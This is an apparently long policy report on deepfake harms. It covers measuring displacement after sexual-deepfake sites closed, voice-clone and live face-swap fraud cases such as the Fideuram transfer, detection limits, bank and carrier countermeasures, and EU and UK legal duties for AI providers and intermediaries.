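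The custom engines searched only the 200 domains, so their results show what Google has indexed, not what an ordinary user sees. Someone who searches Google for a member's name may find these results only after many pages of news and official biographies, or never. A follow-up could run the same names through the normal search page and record how high the results rank.

### Working out how much moved

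After a seizure, an authority can count the sites it has closed. To know whether there is less abuse, it also has to find out what the sites' users did next. The displacement rate expresses this as a single number:

D = rise elsewhere ÷ fall at the target

Suppose that closing a forum stops 1,000 posts a month, and other forums gain 700. The displacement rate, D, is 700/1,000, or 0.7, and the net fall is 1,000 × (1 − 0.7), or 300 posts. If D is 1, the total is unchanged, and if D is above 1, the total has grown. D can also be negative, when the closure frightens people on other forums into posting less.

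Both numbers in the fraction are changes from what would have happened without the closure. If the other forums were already growing and would have gained 400 of those 700 posts anyway, the closure moved only 300. D is then 0.3, and the net fall is 700. An evaluator who ignored the existing growth would report less than half of the benefit. An evaluator who overlooked some of the places people went would overstate it. If another 500 posts moved to a messaging channel that nobody was watching, D is 0.8.

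Counting posts can hide a change in harm. In another invented example, each of the 1,000 posts on the closed forum had 500 viewers, and each of the 700 posts elsewhere has 100. Posts fall by 30%, but views fall by 86%, from 500,000 to 70,000. This is a large improvement for a victim who fears that her colleagues will see the picture, though the number of posts is a better measure for one who cannot bear that the picture exists at all.

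### Estimating what would have happened anyway

No one can observe a forum as it would have been without a closure, but the synthetic control method builds an estimate from comparable places. It works like this for a forum with many sections:

1. Choose the section that the event might affect, something to count each week, such as new posts, and the date of the event.
2. Choose comparison sections, called donors, that the event should not affect.
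3. Give each donor a weight of zero or more, so that the weights add up to one. Using only the weeks before the event, find the weights that make the donors' combined figures follow the affected section as closely as possible.
4. Apply the same weights to the donors' figures after the event. The result estimates what the affected section would have done without it.
5. Subtract the estimate from the real figure for each week, and average the differences.

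In step 3, if Yₜ is the affected section's posts in week t, and Xⱼₜ is the number in donor j, the method chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₜ)²

over the weeks before the event. Suppose that the affected section had 100 posts one week and 110 the next. One donor had 80 and 90, and another had 140 and 150. Weights of two-thirds and one-third reproduce the affected section exactly, since two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 140 is 100, and the same weights give 110 for the second week. After the event, the donors have 90 and 180 posts, so the estimate is 60 + 60, or 120. If the affected section really has 170, the estimated effect is 50 extra posts.

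To judge whether such a gap could be chance, the researcher runs placebo tests, repeating the whole procedure for each donor section as though the event had happened there. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the affected section has the largest ratio among 50 sections, the p-value is 1/50, or 0.02. With only ten sections, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1, however large the effect.

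### Three forums after MrDeepfakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used this method to study the closure of MrDeepfakes. The site grew out of an earlier removal, opening a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes closed after losing a supplier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one and examined what happened on three other sites where people share or request sexual fakes. They name only 4chan, and call the others Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

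The data cover the 48 weeks from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, 23 of them after the House vote. The donors were sections of the same sites for other kinds of pornography. On Website A and Website B, the researchers counted new posts and newly active contributors (people who had not posted for two months). On 4chan, where everyone is anonymous, they counted posts on a board for adult requests. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, and 86.1% asked for an AI-made or otherwise faked sexual image of someone, often a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

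| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
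| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The gap on the 4chan board equals roughly a third of its average of about 10,300 posts a week over the whole study. The gap equals almost half of normal activity on Website A and about a ninth in the "AI-generated" section of Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites and did not suppress it.

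The finding that activity on these forums did not collapse is solid, and it should disappoint anyone who hoped that a new federal crime and the loss of the best-known site would frighten people off. It is less certain whether the extra posts came from MrDeepfakes.

### How much of the rise was displacement

The law and the closure came a week apart, so weekly data cannot separate their effects. The law might have persuaded some people to stop while the closure sent many others to new sites, and the study would measure only the net effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the passage of the Act "caused" an increase, but their design doesn't support that claim, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they can't isolate the effect of either event.

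Posts on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, which is too early to be a response to the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with the event dated 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap barely changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but the ratio in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635, so the earlier date fits the break in the data much better. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. But it is hard to see why someone who expected tougher enforcement would start posting more fakes, unless they were leaving another site that they thought would obey the law.

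A simpler explanation is that the tools improved. Open-weight video models were improving quickly in early 2025, and the first public models in Alibaba's Wan family came out in late February. Better tools would raise the number of AI fakes without affecting the sections for ordinary pornography, which served as the comparison group. The method would then count the whole difference as an effect of the law and the closure. Comparing fakes with AI-made pornography of invented people would have been a better test, because new models affect both.

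Website B allows something close to that comparison, and the result fits poorly with displacement. Its "AI-generated" section grew, but that section accepts any AI-made pornography, including pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" section, which is for pictures altered to look like somebody else and is the site's closest match to NCII, showed no significant change. Users choose the labels themselves, so some may have started to put fakes of real people under "AI-generated". The researchers raise the possibility of changes in tagging and cannot rule it out.

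The 4chan result has different weaknesses. The whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, and its boards may have recovered at different speeds. The requests board also had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first among the ten boards in the final comparison even if nothing had affected it.

The rise is also so large compared with past activity on MrDeepfakes that most of it is likely to be growth that would have happened anyway. Earlier research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on that site, or about 134 posts a week over its seven years. Website A alone gained 737 a week. If all of these had come from MrDeepfakes, the displacement rate would be 5.5 before counting the other two forums. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than average towards the end, and people who had only watched there may have started to post elsewhere.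 Even so, Website A gained roughly 2,560 newly active contributors over 23 weeks, more than had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes, though someone who returned after a long break could count more than once.

The study also does not measure total activity. It leaves out messaging apps, private groups and smaller sites, and it has no weekly figures for MrDeepfakes before it closed. Without those figures, it cannot show how much activity fell at MrDeepfakes, which is the denominator of the displacement rate. Many former users may have stopped altogether while other people joined the three forums. It is equally possible that most former users went to places nobody measured.

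Research on other closures partly supports the idea that users move elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study of two large American sites for sex advertisements that closed in 2018, after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, visits to offshore sites and the number of advertisements had risen significantly. Some bans of hateful communities reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, while others sent users to less visible places.

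The data end almost eight months before the 48-hour duty began, so they cannot show whether the duty works. The duty would probably affect the three sites very differently. Website A appears to ignore removal requests and has infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B seems to honour them, and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it says it blocks. 4chan explains how to request removal, but posts there disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a removal request. Victims of the board's users would therefore gain more if users were stopped from asking for fakes than if the fakes posted in reply were removed.

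### What a better evaluation would record

Most of these weaknesses come from starting to collect data after the event, from whichever sites happened to be available. An authority that plans a seizure, or a regulator that knows when a duty will begin, can start earlier. It would be worth recording:

- weekly posts, contributors and views at the target for several months before the action, because a closed site often leaves no public record;
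- the same figures for a fixed list of likely destinations, including messaging channels, and a regular search for new domains that carry the same files;
- AI-made pornography of invented people, to separate the effect of the measure from that of better tools;
- how many different people the new images depict, and whether they are public figures, since a thousand pictures of one actress and one picture each of a thousand pupils are different problems;
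- the time from a victim's report to removal, and from removal to the next copy, which researchers can track with hashes without keeping the pictures;
- how many lawful pictures platforms removed, and how many they restored.

Platforms already have much of the information about removals. Techdirt argues that they should publish it in their transparency reports, as many do for copyright. The figures would need to separate requests a platform rejected from those it never answered. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by rejecting more requests.

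The Manhattan seizures would be a better case to study than the closure of MrDeepfakes because they affected 12 sites on one known date, and no major American law on fakes took effect that week. The June seizure is harder to interpret because it came three weeks after the removal duty began. To study the September seizures, a researcher could count new fakes on the remaining sites, comparing people who had appeared on the seized sites with similar public figures who had not. If fakes of people from the seized sites rose faster after 14 September, the difference would be a fair estimate of how many fakes moved.

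## Stopping cloned voices and live face swaps

Takedowns do not help against a fraudulent phone call, because there is nothing to remove and the money may be gone within the hour. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in hospital and needed money. The man sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, before he rang the real acquaintance, who had never called him.

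Frauds against businesses often take longer, which gives other companies more time to interrupt them. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes a caller who imitated a trusted business partner over two weeks. The businessman sent several million francs to Asia before he discovered the deception.

### A €95 million fraud, step by step

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, to send about €95 million abroad. The details come from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relied on two unnamed sources, and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which drew on a newspaper's account of the investigation.

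| Step | What happened | Who might have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The fraudsters obtained a sample of a senior lawyer's voice, perhaps from public interviews or conference talks | Practically nobody |
| Cloning | They imitated the voice with an AI tool that neither account names | The seller, if the tool was a commercial online service |
| First message | Someone posing as Intesa's chief executive sent the chairman a WhatsApp message about an urgent foreign deal | WhatsApp |
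| Call | The false lawyer rang to confirm the deal | The phone carrier, or an app if the call went through one |
| Account details | Emails that seemed to come from the law firm said where to send the money | The email provider |
| Payment | The chairman told the finance director to make the transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong | Fideuram and the receiving banks |
| Escape | The fraudsters moved part of the money through more accounts and into cryptocurrency | Other banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the issuers of the coins |

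Most of these companies saw only part of the fraud. WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, and a carrier does not listen to calls. Fideuram saw the payments, but Il Post notes that the sum was normal for this kind of deal at a bank that manages €450 billion. The message also cited technical problems as the reason Intesa was not paying directly. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice.

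Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. A Chinese bank returned €40 million at once, and a Portuguese bank returned more after Milan prosecutors investigated. Reuters puts the total recovered at about €53 million and the amount still missing at €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe, but the banks recovered more than half the money without that person being arrested.

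### What the open tools can do

The Qwen Team's models need only three seconds of speech to clone a voice. Some other open-source voice-cloning tools need a few minutes of speech and a few hours of training on one graphics processor, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026). Some of these tools read typed text aloud, while others convert one person's speech into another person's voice, so the offender can speak instead of typing.

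On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released one such tool, VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later it tried to withdraw the tool by removing the code, because it had discovered people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse, so the episode is not evidence that anyone used VibeVoice for fraud.

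The withdrawal was incomplete, because Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the smaller model and other people have uploaded copies of a larger one. In December 2025 Microsoft released another VibeVoice model, which comes with a selection of ready-made voices and starts producing speech after about 300 milliseconds.

According to the description with one copy of the larger model, Microsoft added an inaudible watermark to the generated speech and logged requests to look for abuse. Only the watermark could still work on a private copy, and someone would have to check for it during the call.

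Live face swaps take more equipment and preparation than voice cloning. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a test of Haotian AI, software that replaces the user's face during video calls and is sold to scammers by its makers. It works with WhatsApp, Zoom and Microsoft Teams, but needs a powerful gaming computer. 404 Media paid $1,998 for a year's use and $498 for a model of its reporter's face. The sellers made the model from a handful of selfies on the day they received them.

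How convincing the face swap looked depended heavily on who was using it. On a man with a different build, sitting in a dim hotel room, the reporter's face looked stretched and unconvincing. It looked much better on a second man whose face was closer in shape, even though he was using a café's public Wi-Fi. The image stayed intact when he passed a hand with closed fingers in front of his face, but warped when he spread his fingers. Asking a caller to pass a hand with spread fingers in front of their face may expose some current fakes, though this probably won't work for long.

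An outside security specialist examined Haotian's software and found that it contained an open face-swap model from InsightFace that anyone can download. InsightFace told 404 Media that its licence allows only research and academic use, and that it could not control what anonymous people did with published code. Haotian's customers could have got much of the technology for free. They seem to be paying mainly for help, since a technician installs the software remotely and a support team explains how to connect it to each calling app.

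### How often investigators can name the tool

No reliable count exists of how many frauds use open-weight models. Reports of the Fideuram and Swiss cases do not name the tool. Haotian is clearly a paid product built on an open model, but 404 Media's test did not link it to a particular theft. The company showed a mock call with the logo of the Washington, DC police, who had warned of impostors on video calls but said they had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes.

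National statistics do not settle the question either. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The FBI cautioned that this might be an undercount, and it probably is, because many victims cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic.

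Calls that imitate a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related total, although these calls get a lot of attention. These totals do not separate open-weight models from commercial services. India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud, according to Seth.

Fraud groups also use closed models. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, examined two sets of software used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines, where many workers are victims of human trafficking. The software's makers had built in leading commercial models to translate messages, write replies and monitor workers. This evidence concerns text, not voices or faces, but it suggests that these groups will use whatever works and is easy to obtain.

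Because so little is known about the tools, measures that work against any of them have an advantage. For example, a bank can delay a suspicious payment without knowing which model produced the voice.

### What phone carriers can and cannot do

American carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate the number that a caller displays. The carrier where a call begins signs it digitally and gives it one of three grades:

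- A means that the carrier knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not established a right to the number.
- C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

The signature authenticates the phone number, not the voice, so a fraudster with a cloned voice and a legitimately rented number can get the highest grade. The system still helps against fraud that depends on displaying someone else's number, but only if carriers check before they sign.

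In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary two days later. The call displayed the number of a former state party official. Lingo Telecom gave it an A, the highest caller ID attestation, without properly checking that the caller was entitled to use that number. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, soon admitted commissioning the call. The voice came from ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning as an online service.

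The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to stricter checks on its customers and on the numbers they display. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges.

The settlement shows that a regulator can make a carrier pay for carrying an impersonation, even if the carrier neither made the recording nor listened to it. Lingo had assets in the United States and needed to keep doing business there. The FCC could also trace the call back from carrier to carrier, which is easier when thousands of people receive the same recording.

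The Kramer case is poor evidence about offenders abroad, because the key people and companies were all within reach of American law. Kramer lived in the United States and admitted what he had done, and ElevenLabs could close the account of a customer who broke its rules. Someone who runs an open-weight model abroad has no such account to close. A single call to a finance director also looks like any other business call in a carrier's records.

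A regulator can still act on the carrier that brings a foreign call into the country. For example, it could require the carrier to block calls from abroad that display a domestic bank's number. This would inconvenience banks with foreign call centres unless they could register those centres. It would not stop a caller who uses a real foreign number.

It would also miss calls and messages that go through an app. In June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable that became public the next month, this person used AI-generated messages to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails. The department thought the aim was probably to obtain information or access to accounts. No government appears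 to have publicly named the person responsible or the tool.

Those voicemails went through Signal, not a phone carrier, so caller authentication would not have stopped them. Signal could close the sender's account after a complaint, but it cannot listen to encrypted messages. An official who received one of the voicemails could have called the State Department to check it.

### Removing the sellers from messaging apps

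Haotian's sellers found customers and provided support through Telegram. The company's public channel disappeared in December 2025, when the magazine WIRED asked Telegram about it, but 404 Media bought the software through Telegram the following year. The payment went to a wallet that had received more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis.

Chainalysis traced more than $4 million to Haotian's wallets since October 2023, or roughly $120,000 a month on average. The one wallet received less than that, so losing the channel may have hurt sales, but Haotian may also have used other wallets. At the prices 404 Media paid, $4 million would buy about 1,600 annual packages with one face each. A fraud group can use one package against many victims, so sales figures are a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

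Governments have put more pressure on the markets where fraud groups buy such services. These "guarantee" markets are networks of Telegram groups where merchants sell stolen data, software and money laundering services. The market holds a deposit from each merchant to compensate customers who do not get what they paid for. According to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, the largest, Huione Guarantee, handled at least $31 billion. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether keeps at about one US dollar.

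In May 2025, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, began proceedings against the Cambodian group that owned Huione Guarantee. Telegram then banned thousands of the market's channels. Payments to it fell almost to zero, but merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione owned 30%. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Tudou's receipts soon matched Huione's earlier volume, which is a displacement rate close to 1 by value.

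The figures cover all trade on these markets, most of it unrelated to cloned voices or faces. They are also not fully independent, because CryptoSlate used data from the tracing company Elliptic, whose co-founder Tom Robinson wrote the RUSI commentary.

Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese law enforcement. China later obtained the extradition of Huione's chairman from Cambodia, so the right government can reach some of the people behind these markets. But a third market, Xinbi, took over as the largest and now handles about $35 million a day.

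Telegram banned Xinbi's channels too in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones. Telegram later said it would no longer prohibit guarantee markets, arguing that they helped Chinese users move money despite state controls. Telegram had shown that it could disrupt a market, but it chose not to continue. Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026.

Financial sanctions may affect these markets less than they would an ordinary business, because the markets settle in USDT, which users can send directly to each other without a bank. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group* (2025) prohibits American financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign banks use these accounts to make and receive payments through American banks. The Justice Department also seized an account used to run the market, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend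 infrastructure used by the Huione group*.

Robinson proposes requiring Tether to identify and freeze wallets involved in this trade. That looks more promising than closing one market at a time, because all these markets depend on the same currency. The markets might switch currencies, but merchants and customers would need to trust the new currency's value and find people willing to exchange it. A mistaken freeze would leave a lawful user without money, so Tether would need a quick way to review its decisions.

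### Detecting a fake during the call

People often fail to recognise cloned voices. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which listeners identified synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time. Neural Defend's detectors did far better in an October 2026 test run by another company, Podonos. They flagged three genuine recordings as fake and made no other errors in 4,524 files.

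Other detectors do much worse on some recent voice models. *RVCBench* (2026) compares them by their equal error rate. A detector gives each recording a score, and its user chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. The equal error rate is the share of fakes the detector misses when that score is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. Guessing would give 50%.

One detector, AASIST, had an equal error rate of 0% on speech from one model and 57% on speech from another. The rate for a second detector, HuBERT-ECAPA, ranged from 1% to about 29%. A bank cannot choose which model a fraudster uses, so it has to plan for the higher error rates. Both detectors made fewer errors on what appear to be later versions of three of the models than on the earlier versions, so newer models are not always harder to detect.

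Detectors also perform poorly on fakes that people have circulated. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the best open detectors' scores fell by about half on a collection of such fakes from 2024, compared with earlier tests. It also reports that most detectors work on a complete recording, whereas a warning is most useful while the caller is still speaking.

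A phone call also changes the sound. The fraudster may play the voice through a loudspeaker, and the phone network then compresses it. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) argues that the data researchers use to build and test detectors usually leaves out these steps. Podonos's results are encouraging, but the low error rate on audio files may not hold on a bad phone line.

False alarms are a problem here, as they are in screening uploaded models. Suppose a bank receives a million calls a month and 100 use a cloned voice. A detector that catches every fake and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine calls would raise about 1,100 alarms, of which 100 are correct. The bank could check that many callers another way. A detector that misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls would catch 95 fakes but raise about 50,000 false alarms.

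The bank can run such a detector only on calls it receives. At Fideuram, the false lawyer called the chairman, so the detector would have had to be on his phone or in the app he was using. Zoom told 404 Media that it would add a warning for synthetic audio and video to its meetings in the summer of 2026. Live face swaps may be hard for such warnings to catch. In a June 2025 study, one established video detector correctly classified about 89% of ordinary test material but classified nearly all of Haotian's samples as genuine.

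### Delaying and recovering the money

A bank transfer can still be recovered for some time after a caller has deceived someone into making it. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before the recipient can move it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team acted in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58%. The cases covered many kinds of fraud, and most probably involved no cloned voice.

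That success rate applies only to cases that reached the team, which presumably offered some hope of finding the money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints that year about business email compromise alone, in which criminals pose as a company's executive or supplier. Victims also may not get frozen money back. Still, the team froze $172 million across the 326 cases that involved transfers abroad, so money can sometimes be frozen even after it is sent to a foreign account.

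Banks can do better when they keep track of accounts linked to earlier suspected frauds. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier, so the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it, without anyone having to recognise a fake. A shared list of suspect accounts, with a way to appeal, would let other banks make the same check.

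British rules also allow a bank to delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank needs such grounds because a delay is a serious burden on someone who is buying a house that day. But the delay gives a frightened parent time to call the child who is supposedly in trouble.

Reimbursement rules give banks a financial reason to use such powers. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to repay most individuals and very small businesses that fraudsters had tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. If the sending bank thinks a £10,000 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, its expected share of the loss is £100, which is well above the cost of phoning the customer. The receiving bank also has a reason to look for accounts that thieves use.

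The British rule does not cover international payments, and Fideuram would have been too large to claim under it. The rule does not deter the thief, who keeps the money whoever bears the loss. Its value depends on whether banks respond by stopping fraudulent payments, rather than just passing the cost on to customers in fees.

The simplest check is to hang up and call back. Seth advises using a number already saved, since one supplied by the caller may lead to the same fraudster. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports an expert's advice that families agree on a safe word. Cloning a voice does not give the offender the real person's phone or the safe word. There seems to be no published trial of how often people remember these checks under pressure, and a fraudster who has taken over the real person's number could defeat a call-back.

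Companies can make the check compulsory for payments to a new account, and a video meeting should not count as a check. In a 2024 case reported by Il Post, an employee in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a secret payment until a video conference with a fake finance chief reassured him, and his company lost $25 million.

The rule also has to apply to senior people. *Week 4*, a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that fraudsters appeal to discretion and urgency so that employees skip the normal procedure. At Fideuram, the finance department received the instruction from the real chairman, who had been deceived, so calling him back would only have confirmed it. To uncover the fraud, someone would have had to call the chief executive or the law firm, on a number that did not come from the emails.

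## Writing legal duties for intermediaries

Model hosts, compute providers and app stores have often acted against impersonation only after journalists or payment companies pressured them. A legal duty could make them act earlier. Its drafters have to decide who owes it, what a company must know before the duty applies, how careful the company must be, how the law will reach companies abroad, and how to protect lawful use.

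The EU has made all of these decisions for sexual material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, and these prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

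Neither point covers fraud or political deception. The ban can cover a tool that clones a woman's voice for a fake sex recording, but not one that clones it to request a bank transfer. Extending the ban to fraud would be hard because fraud is a foreseeable use of almost any good voice-cloning tool. Duties on banks and phone carriers suit fraud better.

### Who owes the duty

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops it or has it developed and offers it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The ban applies to a provider in two cases:

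- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as with a nudifier.
- The system has another purpose, but the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The rule on foreseeable outcomes extends the ban beyond nudifiers. An image editor that undresses people on a plain request can violate the ban even if its provider advertises it for restoring old photographs.

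A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency can therefore keep using a poorly protected editor for product pictures, and accidentally generating a nude image is not a violation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. That may overstate its reach, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and it is unclear whether a teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home is a deployer. National criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place, may still apply to the teenager.

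The ban does not mention model hosts, compute providers, payment companies or app stores. They owe a duty under it only if they are also providers or deployers.

Britain's approach to child abuse material covers fewer tools but more of the people who handle them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The possession offence can cover a hobbyist who keeps such a file and never offers it to anyone. But the developer of a general image model does not commit this offence, however weak the model's safeguards, because the model was not made for that purpose. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools.

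The EU may soon have a similar criminal rule. In June 2026, the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on a directive that covers AI systems designed or adapted to produce child abuse material, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of such material. Parliament and the Council still have to adopt the directive formally, and member states then have to write it into national law.

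### What a company must know

A notice-based duty begins when someone tells the company about a particular item. The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act works this way, and so do the EU's general rules for hosts under the Digital Services Act. The EU rules protect a host from liability for what its users store until it knows the material is illegal, and then require it to act quickly. The weakness is that someone has to find the file first, as with the disguised adapters on Hugging Face.

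The EU ban requires providers to act on what they could have foreseen, so a provider can break it before anyone complains. This standard suits developers and companies that run models, because they can test for the problem themselves. It also requires a way to decide when an outcome is foreseeable and "reproducible", because almost any image model might produce a forbidden picture once in a million attempts.

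A regulator could decide whether an outcome is reproducible using Creţu and colleagues' measure, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. That number is five if half of all attempts succeed, 59 if one in twenty does, and almost 3,000 if one in a thousand does. The regulator could call an outcome reproducible if it takes fewer than, say, 100 attempts, and could judge whether a modification is significant by the time spent altering the model. The regulation sets no such numbers.

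### How careful a company must be

Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the regulation's articles, describes what the EU expects of providers. It lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and accepting reports of it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention, but only if it is possible "without significant technical modification". It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

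This standard resembles negligence, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. In its simplest form, a precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the harm from one incident and P is the number of incidents the precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an image editor to make 1,000 sexual fakes a year, each causing $5,000 of harm. A $300,000 filter would stop 900 of them and prevent $4.5 million of harm, so a careful company would install it. The company would then owe nothing for the remaining 100 fakes under negligence, but would owe $500,000 under strict liability, for a total cost of $800,000 including the filter.

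Both rules give the company a reason to install the filter. But if the editor earns only $600,000 a year, strict liability also gives the company a reason to close the editor. That would prevent the last 100 fakes but deprive every lawful user of the tool. Strict liability would nearly always give the developer of a free open-weight model a reason not to publish it, because the developer would pay for the harm and earn nothing from the benefits. The case for strict liability is much stronger for nudifiers because they have few lawful users.

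A victim who sues for negligence has to prove what the company did or failed to do, which can be hard because the company holds the evidence. British law avoids this problem with "failure to prevent" offences. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for fraud has applied to large organisations since September 2025.

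A legislature could adapt this model to impersonation by making a company liable when a customer uses its service to make NCII, unless the company proves that its safeguards were reasonable. The existing offences concern people who act for the company, such as employees and agents, so the new offence would have to extend to customers. Companies might write procedures that satisfy a court without reducing abuse. A duty to test the safeguards and keep the results would make this harder.

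| Standard | When the company is liable | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Its service causes the harm | Services built for abuse | Can drive out useful general tools |
| Negligence | It omitted a reasonable precaution | Developers, and companies that run models | The company holds the evidence |
| Failure to prevent | The harm occurs and it cannot prove it had reasonable procedures | Large companies that keep records | Paper procedures may be enough |
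| Notice-based duty | It knows of an item and does not act in time | Hosts and platforms that store users' files | Misses whatever nobody reports |

### Applying the EU ban to four actors

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the two prohibitions. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will supplement the Commission's existing guidance on prohibited practices and influence regulators, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation. Until they do, several answers below are uncertain.

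| Actor | Likely answer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Needs adequate safeguards if it releases an AI system | Whether weights alone are a system |
| Maker of an adapter for sexual images of a real person | Has a prohibited purpose | Whether an adapter is a system, and whether sharing it free counts as marketing it |
| Model host | Not a provider just because it stores files | What it owes when it also runs the model |
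| Offshore nudifier | Prohibited | Whether anyone can enforce the ban |

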